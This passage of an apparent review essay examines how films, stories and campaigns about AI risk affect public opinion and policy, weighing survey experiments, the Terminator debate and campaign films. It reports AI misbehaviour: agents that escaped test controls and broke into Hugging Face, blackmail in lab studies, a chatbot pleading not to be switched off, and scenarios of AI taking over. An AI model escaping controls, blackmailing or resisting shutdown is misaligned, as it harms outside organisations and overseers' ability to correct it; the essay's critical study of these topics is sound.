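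Asking different questions before and after reading can also hide an effect. Agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell by 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, but the later statements were more extreme, including one that people might be unable to switch off advanced AI. Among readers of the four ordinary packets, agreement fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points. All five groups started almost level, so the Doomsday readers finished as the most worried about losing control. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the Doomsday group, but comparing it with the changes in the other groups would have been more informative.

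### Putting the reader in the disaster

General warnings about humanity may fail to move people because they seem to be about somebody else. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps a person write a story about a disaster in their own life. After the person answers questions about their circumstances, the program writes the opening and suggests how to continue whenever the person stops typing. People accepted only about 17 percent of the suggestions. The program mostly contributed physical details, such as streets and kitchens, while the people wrote about being worried or panicking.

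The researchers tested this on two topics, neither of them AI. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the treatment group used the program to write about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut funding for medical training. In the other, with 894 participants, the treatment group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read a fixed story on the same topic, and another used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

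| Difference, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against the fixed story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, against irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, against the fixed story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, against irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Writing a personal story made both risks feel much closer, but it reliably changed policy opinions only for satellites. Subtracting one row from another gives a rough estimate of the fixed stories' effects. Compared with irrelevant writing, they made the risks feel closer by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, but they raised support for satellite security by only about 0.13 and didn't raise support for science funding. A short story by someone else can apparently make a danger feel closer without much changing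 what readers want the government to do about it.

The comparison isn't entirely fair because the fixed stories weren't written to compete with the personal ones. In the fixed story about science funding, doctors cured a girl's cancer with a new treatment, while people using the program wrote about going without care. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore can't say whether their program did better because the stories were personal, because people wrote them themselves, or because the events were worse.

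Ashkinaze and colleagues think opinions about science funding moved less because people had already made up their minds. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. This explanation remains a guess because the researchers also changed the opinion questions between the experiments. But in both experiments, the program tended to have larger effects on people who knew little about the subject. AI is now in the news constantly, and most Americans have an opinion about it. If the researchers are right, a story about AI would probably change fewer minds today than it would have ten years ago.

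The experiments also give some reason to doubt that absorption in a story is what changes people's minds. After accounting for how close the risk felt to them, participants who used the program were no more absorbed than readers of the fixed story. The feeling of closeness was also more strongly related to the change in opinion than absorption was. Because the researchers measured all of these together at the end, they can't be sure which caused which.

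Participants described how such stories go wrong. Some didn't believe the 14-month wait, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Others became so involved in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy, which could easily happen to the audience of a film about one family fleeing robots. The program also made things up, suggesting that one participant phone an aunt who had died.

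### A book talk at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on AI and extinction that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what people said about the danger when they arrived and when they left.

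About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, assuming companies developed it mostly unimpeded. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93 percent, so it had little room to rise, and it reached 96 percent.

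This design can show how much people's answers changed. Because only about an hour passed between the surveys, it can also rule out some other causes, such as a news story or a new product. If Kestin and Soares had waited six months, a six-point rise might have had nothing to do with the talk.

The survey can't show which part of the evening changed people's answers. Some people may have found the arguments convincing. Others may have given a higher number because a speaker they liked had just asked them, in effect, whether he was right, or because they had spent an hour thinking about extinction, in which case a good film would have had the same effect. The survey's anonymity should reduce the social pressure but won't remove it. Yi's study of the comic *Black Box* also lacked a comparison group, but the lack matters more here because one of the researchers was the speaker.

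People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the 10 who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments found a similar pattern. But Kestin and Soares asked about previous knowledge only at the end. People who had just learned a lot might have decided that they had known very little before, which would produce some of the pattern by itself.

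The results also apply only to people who came and stayed. They were interested enough in the subject to spend an evening on it, and they arrived thinking that a catastrophe was about as likely as not. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the average change among those who stayed overstates the average change for the whole audience.

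The survey would have been more useful if the organisers had randomly given half the audience the questions on the way in and the other half the same questions on the way out. Nobody would have answered twice, so nobody could have changed their answer to seem open-minded. To reduce social pressure from Soares's presence, the organisers could also have emailed everyone the questions a month later.

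### A story against an argument

The table puts the experiments side by side, together with the Harvard survey.

| What people saw or did | People | Main result for opinions | Asked again later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film with a friendly robot, or another film | 56 | No clear change in willingness to use a robot | Yes, after about 16 days |
| The phrase "killer robots", or questions about films first | 1,000 | No change overall; devoted viewers more opposed when reminded of films | No |
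| Hopeful or frightening sentence, with or without pictures | 1,936 | 0.17 standard deviations between the sentences; nothing clear from pictures alone | No |
| Headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits | Over 10,000 | More fear of catastrophe, no less concern about present harms | Not reported |
| Made-up news article on benefits or risks | About 3,000 | Support for AI up 0.24 or down 0.67 points out of 7 | No |
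| Doomsday packet | 97 | Darker view of AI's effect on society | No |
| Personal story written with a program, or a fixed story | 1,901 | Support for a policy up 0.16 or 0.54 standard deviations | No |
| Talk about extinction | 89 | Average estimate up 6 percentage points | No |

None of these studies presented the same claim about AI risk both as a story and as an argument. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether fiction has any special power over opinions about AI or whether the articles worked better only because they contained more reasons. The closest is a 2015 experiment by Martina Mara and Markus Appel, described by Appel and colleagues, in which people who read a brief story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. This suggests that a story can make a machine seem friendlier than a description does, but the experiment wasn't about whether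 the machine is dangerous.

A proper test would start with one claim, for example that an AI might resist being switched off because it couldn't then finish its task. One group would read a short story in which this happens, another would read an essay explaining it, and a third would read an unrelated story. The story and the essay would contain the same facts and be about the same length. The researchers would need about 540 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between Bingaman and colleagues' two sentences.

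Researchers would also need to ask everyone again some weeks later, because stories and arguments may fade at different speeds. *Persuasive effects of fictional narratives increase over time* is the title of a 2007 paper by Appel and Tobias Richter. Such an increase could happen because readers forget that a claim came from a made-up story before they forget the claim itself. If that happens with stories about AI, an experiment that stops after ten minutes will underestimate fiction's effect. But readers of an essay might also forget its reasoning within a month, or come to agree with it after seeing a real system keep running after being told to stop.

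## Should people who warn about AI compare it to The Terminator?

In March 2021 the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast The Weeds and asked his guest, Kelsey Piper, whether that danger was real. Piper takes AI risk seriously, but she said it didn't look much like *The Terminator*. She thought stories about robots that hate humanity had damaged work on the problem by making the whole subject seem ridiculous to people. She thought the cigarette company Philip Morris was a better comparison.

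Her answer prompted a pseudonymous writer, skluug, to publish "AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not" on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. skluug would have told Yglesias that the time travel was nonsense but that the part about AI could happen. Piper and skluug both want people to take the danger seriously, but they disagree about what the film depicts and how mentioning it affects an audience.

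### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky was already trying to keep films out of the conversation in 2007. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* he complains that when he brings up advanced AI, people mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots first more than half the time. (They can't have been typical, since fewer than 2 percent of Brewer and colleagues' respondents named *The Terminator* unprompted.) His argument has roughly these premises:

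1. Storytellers choose events that make a good story, so a story isn't a forecast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, though this may be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots.
2. Correcting for that bias isn't enough, because an author has to settle every detail and can't write "I don't know".
3. A very detailed possibility needs a lot of evidence before it is even worth considering, and a film supplies none.
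4. People who start from a film still treat it as something like a historical case, and it decides which questions they ask.

He concludes that people should discuss AI in its own right and not begin with a film.

Yudkowsky puts the third premise in terms of bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If the future in *The Matrix* is one of 2^100 equally likely futures (about a 1 followed by 30 zeros), it takes 98 bits to narrow them down to four and only two more to pick one. Someone who starts by asking whether AIs will keep us in capsules has skipped the 98 bits of evidence needed to narrow the possibilities that far.

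Yudkowsky mostly has anecdotes to support the fourth premise. People ask him about the nuclear war that a very smart AI causes in *The Terminator* as if it were a historical event. He once made a similar mistake himself when somebody used a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

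The first three premises seem right, and they show that a film isn't evidence about AI, but it doesn't follow that nobody should mention one. A doctor who compares a clogged artery to a blocked drain isn't offering the drain as evidence. skluug similarly uses *The Terminator* to illustrate the claims that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Those claims are vague enough to need far fewer than 98 bits.

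*From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a blog post published three months after Yudkowsky's essay, quotes a reader's complaint that "hard-core futurists" had begun to dismiss all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future.

### What Skynet does in the films

In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers from the Sapience Project, a London think tank, Eden (2016) argues that film versions of superintelligent AI are not scientific hypotheses. Critics attack a film's plot and believe they have refuted the researchers, and some attribute the plots to researchers who had rejected them. Eden writes that this confusion "has often derailed the debate" and gives two press articles as examples.

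According to Eden, the serious concern is that AI will be indifferent to people, not that it will hate them. Hunters, for example, drove the sea mink to extinction without wanting it gone. For policymakers who need a story, Eden recommends *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a careless trainee loses control of forces he set loose.

Eden, like many others who reject the comparison, describes Skynet as malevolent. skluug found no hatred in the films' dialogue. In the first film, Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, its operators try to shut it down and it fights back. This resembles what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, in which an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then reach the goal. skluug suspects that people are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives a speech about how disgusting humans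 are.

| | The first two *Terminator* films | The technical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Skynet runs military defence and protects itself | An AI protects itself as a means to almost any goal |
| Malice | None in the dialogue about its motives | None needed |
| Consciousness | Skynet becomes self-aware just before it attacks | Not needed |
| Speed | Self-aware 25 days after going online, and decides on extermination in a microsecond | Disputed: one system might become dangerous quickly, or people might lose control gradually |
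| Robot bodies | Humanoid robots hunt people | Not needed |
| Human resistance | A long war that people can win | A much cleverer AI would probably win at once |

So skluug is right about malice, but self-defence is different from indifference. The sea mink never threatened anybody, and an AI could kill people by taking resources they depend on, even if they left it alone. A viewer of *Terminator 2* might reasonably conclude that everyone would have lived if the operators hadn't panicked.

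skluug doesn't discuss consciousness, but *Terminator 2* makes self-awareness the moment when the danger starts, so someone who believed the film might wait for a chatbot to wake up before worrying about it.

In *Followup on Terminator*, skluug collects readers' objections and accepts several, calling the failure to address killer robots the "most glaring hole" in the first post. One reader complained that the films spend three hours undermining the message for every ten minutes they devote to it, because people keep winning physical fights they would never get the chance to have. skluug had said earlier that AI risk is "worse than Terminator" if superintelligence is the real worry. Even if that is true, imagining a robot standing on skulls doesn't help people picture the actual work, which skluug describes as researchers trying to solve a technical problem.

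Some of those who rejected the comparison didn't know the film very well. Dylan Matthews's Vox article "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier" was based on two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Matthews thought the machines in the second scenario gained influence by persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence to include control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". Someone who appears to be Matthews admitted in a comment under skluug's post that he hadn't seen the film for a while. Another reader, Aryeh Englander, had often repeated that Skynet was nothing like the real concern before he watched *Terminator 2* for the first time and found it wasn't so far off.

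James Cameron, who directed both films, recently said "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen", according to WTOP. But a reader who looked up Cameron's views on AI for skluug's second post found that he worried mainly about lost privacy and deepfakes, which he thought a real Skynet would use to bring down humanity.

### Who is listening?

skluug's first post accuses people who deny the resemblance of motivated reasoning. They know that listeners find the film silly, so they say AI risk is different, and then describe machines that kill everybody. The audience is left wondering whether it has misunderstood. skluug called this "fundamentally dishonest", but withdrew the phrase in the second post as too idealistic, because whether one thing is "like" another is partly a matter of taste.

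A reader called Mauricio pointed out that engineers and officials are busy and decide quickly whether an idea deserves their attention. They may also suspect that the speaker's worry comes from a film. skluug was thinking of the general public, whose support governments would need before spending heavily on AI safety, and thought a film everybody knows would help win that support.

As a precedent, skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how asteroid defence won political support in the 1990s, helped by the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. But the films weren't the only cause, because a comet had just hit Jupiter and made the news. Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating that success with other risks.

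Englander's experience also supports skluug. When he explains AI risk, people who think of *The Terminator* easily set aside the time travel, and the film seems to make the danger feel more real to them. But this is his impression of his own conversations, and people who find a speaker ridiculous don't always say so. Another reader sensibly proposed testing the messages.

Until somebody does, someone asked Yglesias's question could say that a machine might resist being switched off, as Skynet does, but that it wouldn't need to be conscious or have a robot body. This answer is accurate, takes about ten seconds, and avoids telling the listener that a reasonable association is stupid.

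### "Just science fiction"

Sceptics make the comparison too, to dismiss the subject. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people worried about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Mind Matters titled its 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious*.

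*Facing AI extinction* (2023), a New Scientist essay by an AI researcher, explains this attitude historically. By 2012, after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they matched human intelligence and were working on narrower tasks. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed it as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. The essay's author at first assumed that colleagues must have good reasons not to worry, but after ten years in the field thought the main reasons were cultural.

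A warning about AI is neither more nor less likely to be true because it resembles a story. Writers have imagined rebellious robots since at least *R.U.R.* in 1920, when nobody could have known whether AI would be dangerous. Rebellion makes a good plot, so they would have written these stories whether or not the danger was real. Jules Verne wrote about journeys to the Moon and towards the centre of the Earth, and people have since made only the first. skluug makes the opposite mistake to Green's by concluding that people write about AI turning on humanity because it could really happen.

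Better critics examine the argument itself. Lawfare's review of the same book says its case depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) also uses the word "stories", but its title objects that nobody could prove them wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that objection by saying what evidence would change their minds, but they can't do much to answer Green's joke.

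### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Journalists could now compare the films with a real event.

In NPR's discussion that September, the host Scott Detrow said he couldn't believe that James Cameron's old films now felt like real warnings. "Friends, we saw the movie," he said, and explained that an AI with too much power will seize control and come to kill you. He added that he didn't think AI was anywhere close to seizing nuclear silos. Detrow cites the film as though it were a precedent, which is what Yudkowsky's fourth premise describes.

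His colleague Geoff Brumfiel was more struck by the messages the agents sent one another, which he found zany and weird. The agents had attacked Hugging Face as a way of doing their task, though nobody had told them to. The episode reminded him of the end of *Ex Machina*, when viewers realise they have never known what Ava was thinking. He called it "sci-fi coming to life" but didn't think the world was heading for the *Terminator* scenario yet.

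Rojas (2026), in *Forget Skynet*, argues that HAL is a better warning than Skynet. HAL has to give the astronauts accurate information while hiding the purpose of their mission from them. In an early screenplay, Mission Control says outright that his instructions to lie conflicted with his programming to tell the truth. HAL comes to see the crew as a threat to the mission and starts killing them, without needing to hate them. Rojas connects this with the summer's events by citing OpenAI's own investigation, which named persistence as one cause. Some agents gave up on tasks they apparently couldn't solve, while others that used more reasoning effort tried increasingly risky methods.

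HAL is a better match than Skynet in some ways, because he has an ordinary job and no army, and the trouble begins with his instructions. But HAL is caught between two orders, and an agent that won't give up on a test is more like another of Rojas's examples, a car that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and drives through a playground. HAL also calls himself a conscious entity and begs for his life, so his story is no better than Skynet's at showing people that a dangerous machine needn't feel anything.

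The change in coverage is easy to exaggerate, and nobody seems to have counted the articles. Lala (2026), in *'I'm afraid, Dave'*, was already using HAL as a warning in February, prompted by an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei. BGR's *The '60s Vision Of AI Vs. The Reality In 2026* also said that some AIs had begun to act like HAL, but it relied on studies in which models resorted to blackmail and didn't mention the break-in. In October, Naidoo (2026), in *Hurtling into the unknown as science fiction becomes fact*, thought the warnings had come too late. Writers cited much the same films before and after July, but the later writers could point to a real break-in.

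### Talking about jobs and children instead

Piper and skluug both assume that people will respond to warnings about extinction if the warnings are put the right way. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think that most people won't, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate anything that grows exponentially, and take less interest in dangers they can't connect with their own lives. They think campaigners should talk about harms closer to home. They also think films such as *The Terminator* help people imagine losing control of AI, but make that danger seem to belong with superhero villains.

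They also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the subject, but stayed far below searches for "AI suicide". Those jumped after news reports about people who had killed themselves, two of them American teenagers. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the second teenager's death was in the news.

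Their main evidence is a test that October in which 1,063 Americans judged 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about existential risk came last overall, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

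This is decent evidence about which messages people prefer, and it fits the October 2026 poll in which far more Americans saw a high risk to jobs than a high risk of extinction. But people had to pick a best and a worst message even if they found all 18 moving or all 18 dull, so the test can show that other messages beat warnings about extinction, but not that those warnings fail. It also didn't measure whether people would act on a message, such as by signing a petition or calling a politician. And because the messages were single sentences, the test provides little evidence about films.

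The psychological explanation is weaker. The paper's best example of what gets the public's attention is stories about teenage suicide, which should put people off if reminders of death do. Personal relevance explains the results better. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms applies to AI. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of one, which suggests that people don't simply shut such warnings out.

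Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI and so has an interest in finding that the public can be mobilised. The team had already chosen to focus on jobs and relationships after a survey in five countries that June, and they present the message test as validation of that choice. But they also say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had some reason to hope for the opposite result.

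*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends talking about extinction directly and cites encouraging conversations with officials in Washington. It also quotes praise from readers of advance copies, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, but people who agree to endorse a book are a poor sample. And a blunt warning that works on officials could still bore voters.

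To test the Seismic argument, researchers could randomly show people a message about extinction, a message about jobs, or no message, and count how many wrote to their representative that month. If the extinction message led as many people to write as the jobs message did, Trippenbach and colleagues would be wrong about what mobilises people. Researchers could also test Piper's and skluug's claims by adding "like *The Terminator*" to half of the extinction messages and repeating the experiment with engineers and officials.

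The last step of the argument would take longer to check. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and chatbots will produce safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They accept that this might not happen. Legislators could respond to a teenager's death by setting a minimum age for chatbots, which would not stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's computers.

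## What have campaigners, governments and AI companies done with fiction?

People who want to change AI policy seldom wait for experiments like these before making films and stories and showing them to any willing audience. Some politicians also watch science fiction on their own initiative. It is usually possible to find out who saw a film and what they did afterwards, but much harder to find out whether they would have done it anyway.

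### Two presidents at Camp David

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, the presidential retreat, on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016). A few days later Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether somebody could really break into the military's computers like that. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, that gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting government computers.

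Evidence that a film influenced a government rarely gets better than this. The president saw the film, asked a question that came straight from it, and got an answer that called for action. But Kaplan was writing more than thirty years later, and the directive took fifteen months, during which other events could also have influenced it. That same summer, for example, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee made national news by breaking into dozens of real computer systems.

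Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that computers shared by many users would be hard to secure, and the screenwriters of *WarGames* consulted him. The film probably didn't give the government a new idea, but it drew the president's attention to a warning that specialists had been repeating for sixteen years.

Reagan also took only one of the film's two lessons. He asked about the boy who breaks in, and the directive dealt with break-ins. He seems to have been less troubled by the computer that can't tell a game from a war, which is the part closest to AI risk.

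In 2023 Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film's opening minutes, an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and that day *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quoted Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with him. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Two days later Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order.

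Reed's remark suggests that Biden was worried about AI before the film started, and the dates support this. The film reached American cinemas in July 2023. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Reed had already hosted Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and his colleagues at the White House that spring. In June, Biden met campaigners in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. Boak and O'Brien also count two meetings of his science advisory council and two of his Cabinet that covered AI.

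The order doesn't read like a response to the Entity either. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists privacy, civil rights, consumers, workers and competition among its aims, alongside safety and security. According to Boak and O'Brien, Biden prioritised labelling AI-generated material because he had seen fake images and wanted to stop fraudsters from cloning the voices of people's relatives. The Entity imitates a character's voice in the film, but Biden had heard real voice cloning, so his concern need not have come from the film.

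The closest match is the requirement that leading developers share their safety test results with the government. Even that built on voluntary commitments the companies had already made. If Biden had watched a western that weekend, he would very likely have signed much the same order. Anyone who thinks otherwise could look for drafts from before and after his visit to Camp David and see whether anything changed. (Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

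Reagan's case is stronger evidence of a film's influence because an official investigated a specific question from the film. Biden's rests on an aide's quotable remark to reporters on a day when the White House wanted coverage of the order. Both presidents were also watching for entertainment, so neither case shows that a campaigner could get the same result on purpose.

### Slaughterbots in Geneva

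The Future of Life Institute made *Slaughterbots* (2017), a film of about eight minutes, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, an executive shows a cheerful audience a drone that fits in his palm, recognises faces and carries just enough explosive to kill one person. Soon, unidentified attackers use swarms of these drones to murder politicians from one party and students who shared a political video online. The drones follow their orders throughout. Russell then appears as himself and warns that the technology is close but that there is still time to stop it.

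In November 2017, campaigners showed the film in Geneva to diplomats who were meeting at the United Nations to discuss autonomous weapons and who could grant what the campaigners wanted. The film reached the public the same week and soon passed two million views on YouTube.

The talks have moved slowly since then. In 2023, six years after the screening, the governments involved asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group is due to report to a conference planned for November 2026. The UN secretary-general had asked for a treaty by the end of 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can delay it.

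Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, so *Slaughterbots* didn't start the talks. The film may have kept some delegations interested, but nobody has shown that it changed any country's position. The public may not have needed much persuading either, since opposition to the weapons was already high in the survey described in Good Authority. The film could still have made opponents care more, which the survey didn't test.

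Soon after the film's release, the weapons analyst Paul Scharre objected that its plot ignores defences. Even a net can stop a very small drone. The objection is fair, since nobody in the film puts up a net, but nets protect buildings better than they protect people outdoors.

A more awkward problem is that a treaty binds governments, but the film's killers are anonymous. Someone willing to murder students would not be deterred by a treaty. The campaigners' best reply is that a ban would stop arms companies from making such drones by the million, so murderers would find them much harder to buy. The film makes part of this argument by opening with a sales pitch, but viewers have to work out the rest.

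### The AI Doc

Harris also appears in the most prominent AI campaign film so far, the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in March 2026. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his son would live in, so he and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, interviewed dozens of people. The Associated Press's *Dueling documentaries illuminate the promise and perils of artificial intelligence* describes the film as bouncing between despair and elation. Yudkowsky is so pessimistic that he advises people not to have more children, while the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis expects AI to give people powers they could once hardly imagine.

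Roher also interviewed Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg declined, and Elon Musk agreed but never turned up. Amodei compares AI to a train and says that anyone who steps in front of it is "just going to get squished." The remark is odd coming from someone who runs an AI company, but it conveys the pressure of competition better than most fiction does. Unlike *Artificial*, which had to imagine what such men say in private, Roher's film is limited to what they were willing to say on camera.

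Few people saw *The AI Doc* in a cinema. According to The Numbers, it took $646,020 in 786 theatres on its opening weekend, or $822 per theatre. If tickets cost about $12, the average theatre sold fewer than 70 over three days. The film took $1,271,825 in the United States and Canada in two weeks, which at the same price is around 106,000 tickets. It went on sale for home viewing on 14 April and later came to the streaming service Peacock, where it may have found a much larger audience.

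By comparison, *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, in which the Entity returns, opened with $77 million a year earlier, almost 120 times as much. A campaigner who only wanted people to see a dangerous AI on screen would do better to rely on blockbusters like this one, but its audience came for the stunts, and the film didn't give them a list of things to do.

Roher's film ends with experts suggesting five direct forms of action, according to Reality TV World's *Sundance movie review*. Viewers can scan a code on the screen with a phone to reach a website. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a page by the non-profit that Harris co-founded, offers a discussion guide and a "roadmap" of seven principles with specific laws and design standards. It also invites people to join what it calls the Human Movement.

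The organisers could count how many people scanned the code and how many of them later took any action. These counts would be better evidence than ticket sales, but there don't seem to be any published figures, or any study of the film's effect on viewers' opinions.

Harris has said he hopes the film will be like *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change, presumably meaning that everyone will have heard of it. Researchers have published only a handful of studies, mostly based on surveys, on how Gore's film affected its audience, so there is better evidence that it became famous than that it persuaded people.

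Real hacks by AI systems have also made Roher's film harder to evaluate. In *The AI Doc* (2026), an October interview with Democracy Now!, Roher said he was "really scared" and struggling to put what he had learned out of his mind. Several hacks had happened by then, so if someone saw the film in March and was more worried in October, the news might have been the cause. Harris argued in the same interview that companies and countries will stop racing once they are more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to one another. If he is right, the hacks may have helped his cause more than the film has.

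Universities could still test it. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) describes a well-attended campus screening followed by a panel. Its organiser, Daniel Rockmore, had seen the film and thought it would start a good discussion. A university could hold two screenings a week apart, randomly assign the students who sign up to one or the other, then ask both groups the same questions between the screenings and compare their answers.

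### Did the film get its facts right?

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* that the film treats unsupported predictions of extinction as one respectable side of a debate. She also objects that it places Harris between the optimists and the pessimists, even though his organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included "messaging cohesion" among people concerned about existential risk. She says the producers chose the subject after Harris approached them and they watched his earlier presentation, *The AI Dilemma*.

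Viewers should have heard about the grant, though it doesn't make Harris wrong. The film is closer to a campaign than to a survey of opinion, because it guides its audience towards one interviewee's conclusion and then sends them to a website to act on it.

Some of Weiss-Blatt's factual complaints are valid. In the film, Jeffrey Ladish, who studies AI risk, tells Roher that Anthropic's model learned to blackmail people on its own. Weiss-Blatt points out that the researchers tried hundreds of prompts and put heavy pressure on the model before it resorted to blackmail. Both statements can be true, since nobody told the model to blackmail anyone. But a viewer who hears only the first will think the model did this unprompted in ordinary use.

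Weiss-Blatt is less convincing about regulation. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and campaigns for limits on AI, says in the film that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this false and lists laws that already cover AI, such as those on discrimination, consumer protection and privacy. But Leahy was talking about development, and most of these laws apply to what a company does with a system or sells to the public. A health inspector can close a sandwich shop before anyone falls ill, while most of the laws on her list give nobody a similar power over a company that is training a new model. Leahy still exaggerates, because parts of these laws, such as those on privacy, also affect how developers collect data.

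The same Associated Press article also covers the film *Deepfaking Sam Altman*. Its director, Adam Bhala Lough, spent months trying to interview Altman, then gave up and commissioned a chatbot that looked and talked like him. In one scene, the bot tries to persuade Lough not to switch it off, for the sake of "the greater good". The setup probably invited a dramatic answer, because Lough had the chatbot made to star in his film and then threatened to turn it off. The scene is therefore weak evidence that AI has an instinct for self-preservation, though the article treats it as a demonstration of one. Testing for that instinct would take repeated trials, with no camera and no famous character for the bot to play.

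### Stories by people who work on AI risk

Yudkowsky warned in 2007 against using fiction as evidence, but he has written a good deal of fiction himself. His 2023 short story "Comp Sci in 2027" is a conversation between a student and a teaching assistant. The student's compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, contains an AI and has stopped obeying the comments in his code. It took offence because he named a function that checks whether pixels are dark or light "color_discriminator", and it has decided that his program is racist. Renaming the function won't help now, and compilers gossip, so others will hear about it.

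The story is mostly a complaint about companies. In its world, "AI safety" means protecting the brands of big software firms, and everyone knows that the AIs only pretend not to be self-aware. Some readers thought it was very funny, while one called it a straw man that extended the irritations of 2023 into the future. Another gave a 70 percent chance that people in 2027 would not have to negotiate with their devices to get basic tasks done.

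In a passing joke, the assistant says it would be futile to try to keep a compiler inside its box, because its makers train it to find security flaws. Less than three years later, OpenAI's agents did break out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. But the story contains dozens of jokes, and a reader who looks for one that came true will usually find one. The line is still not evidence by the standard Yudkowsky himself set in 2007.

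*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors. It describes month by month how an invented company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. The systems become much cleverer than the people supervising them, and their goals are not quite what the company wanted. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and the AI eventually kills nearly everybody with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

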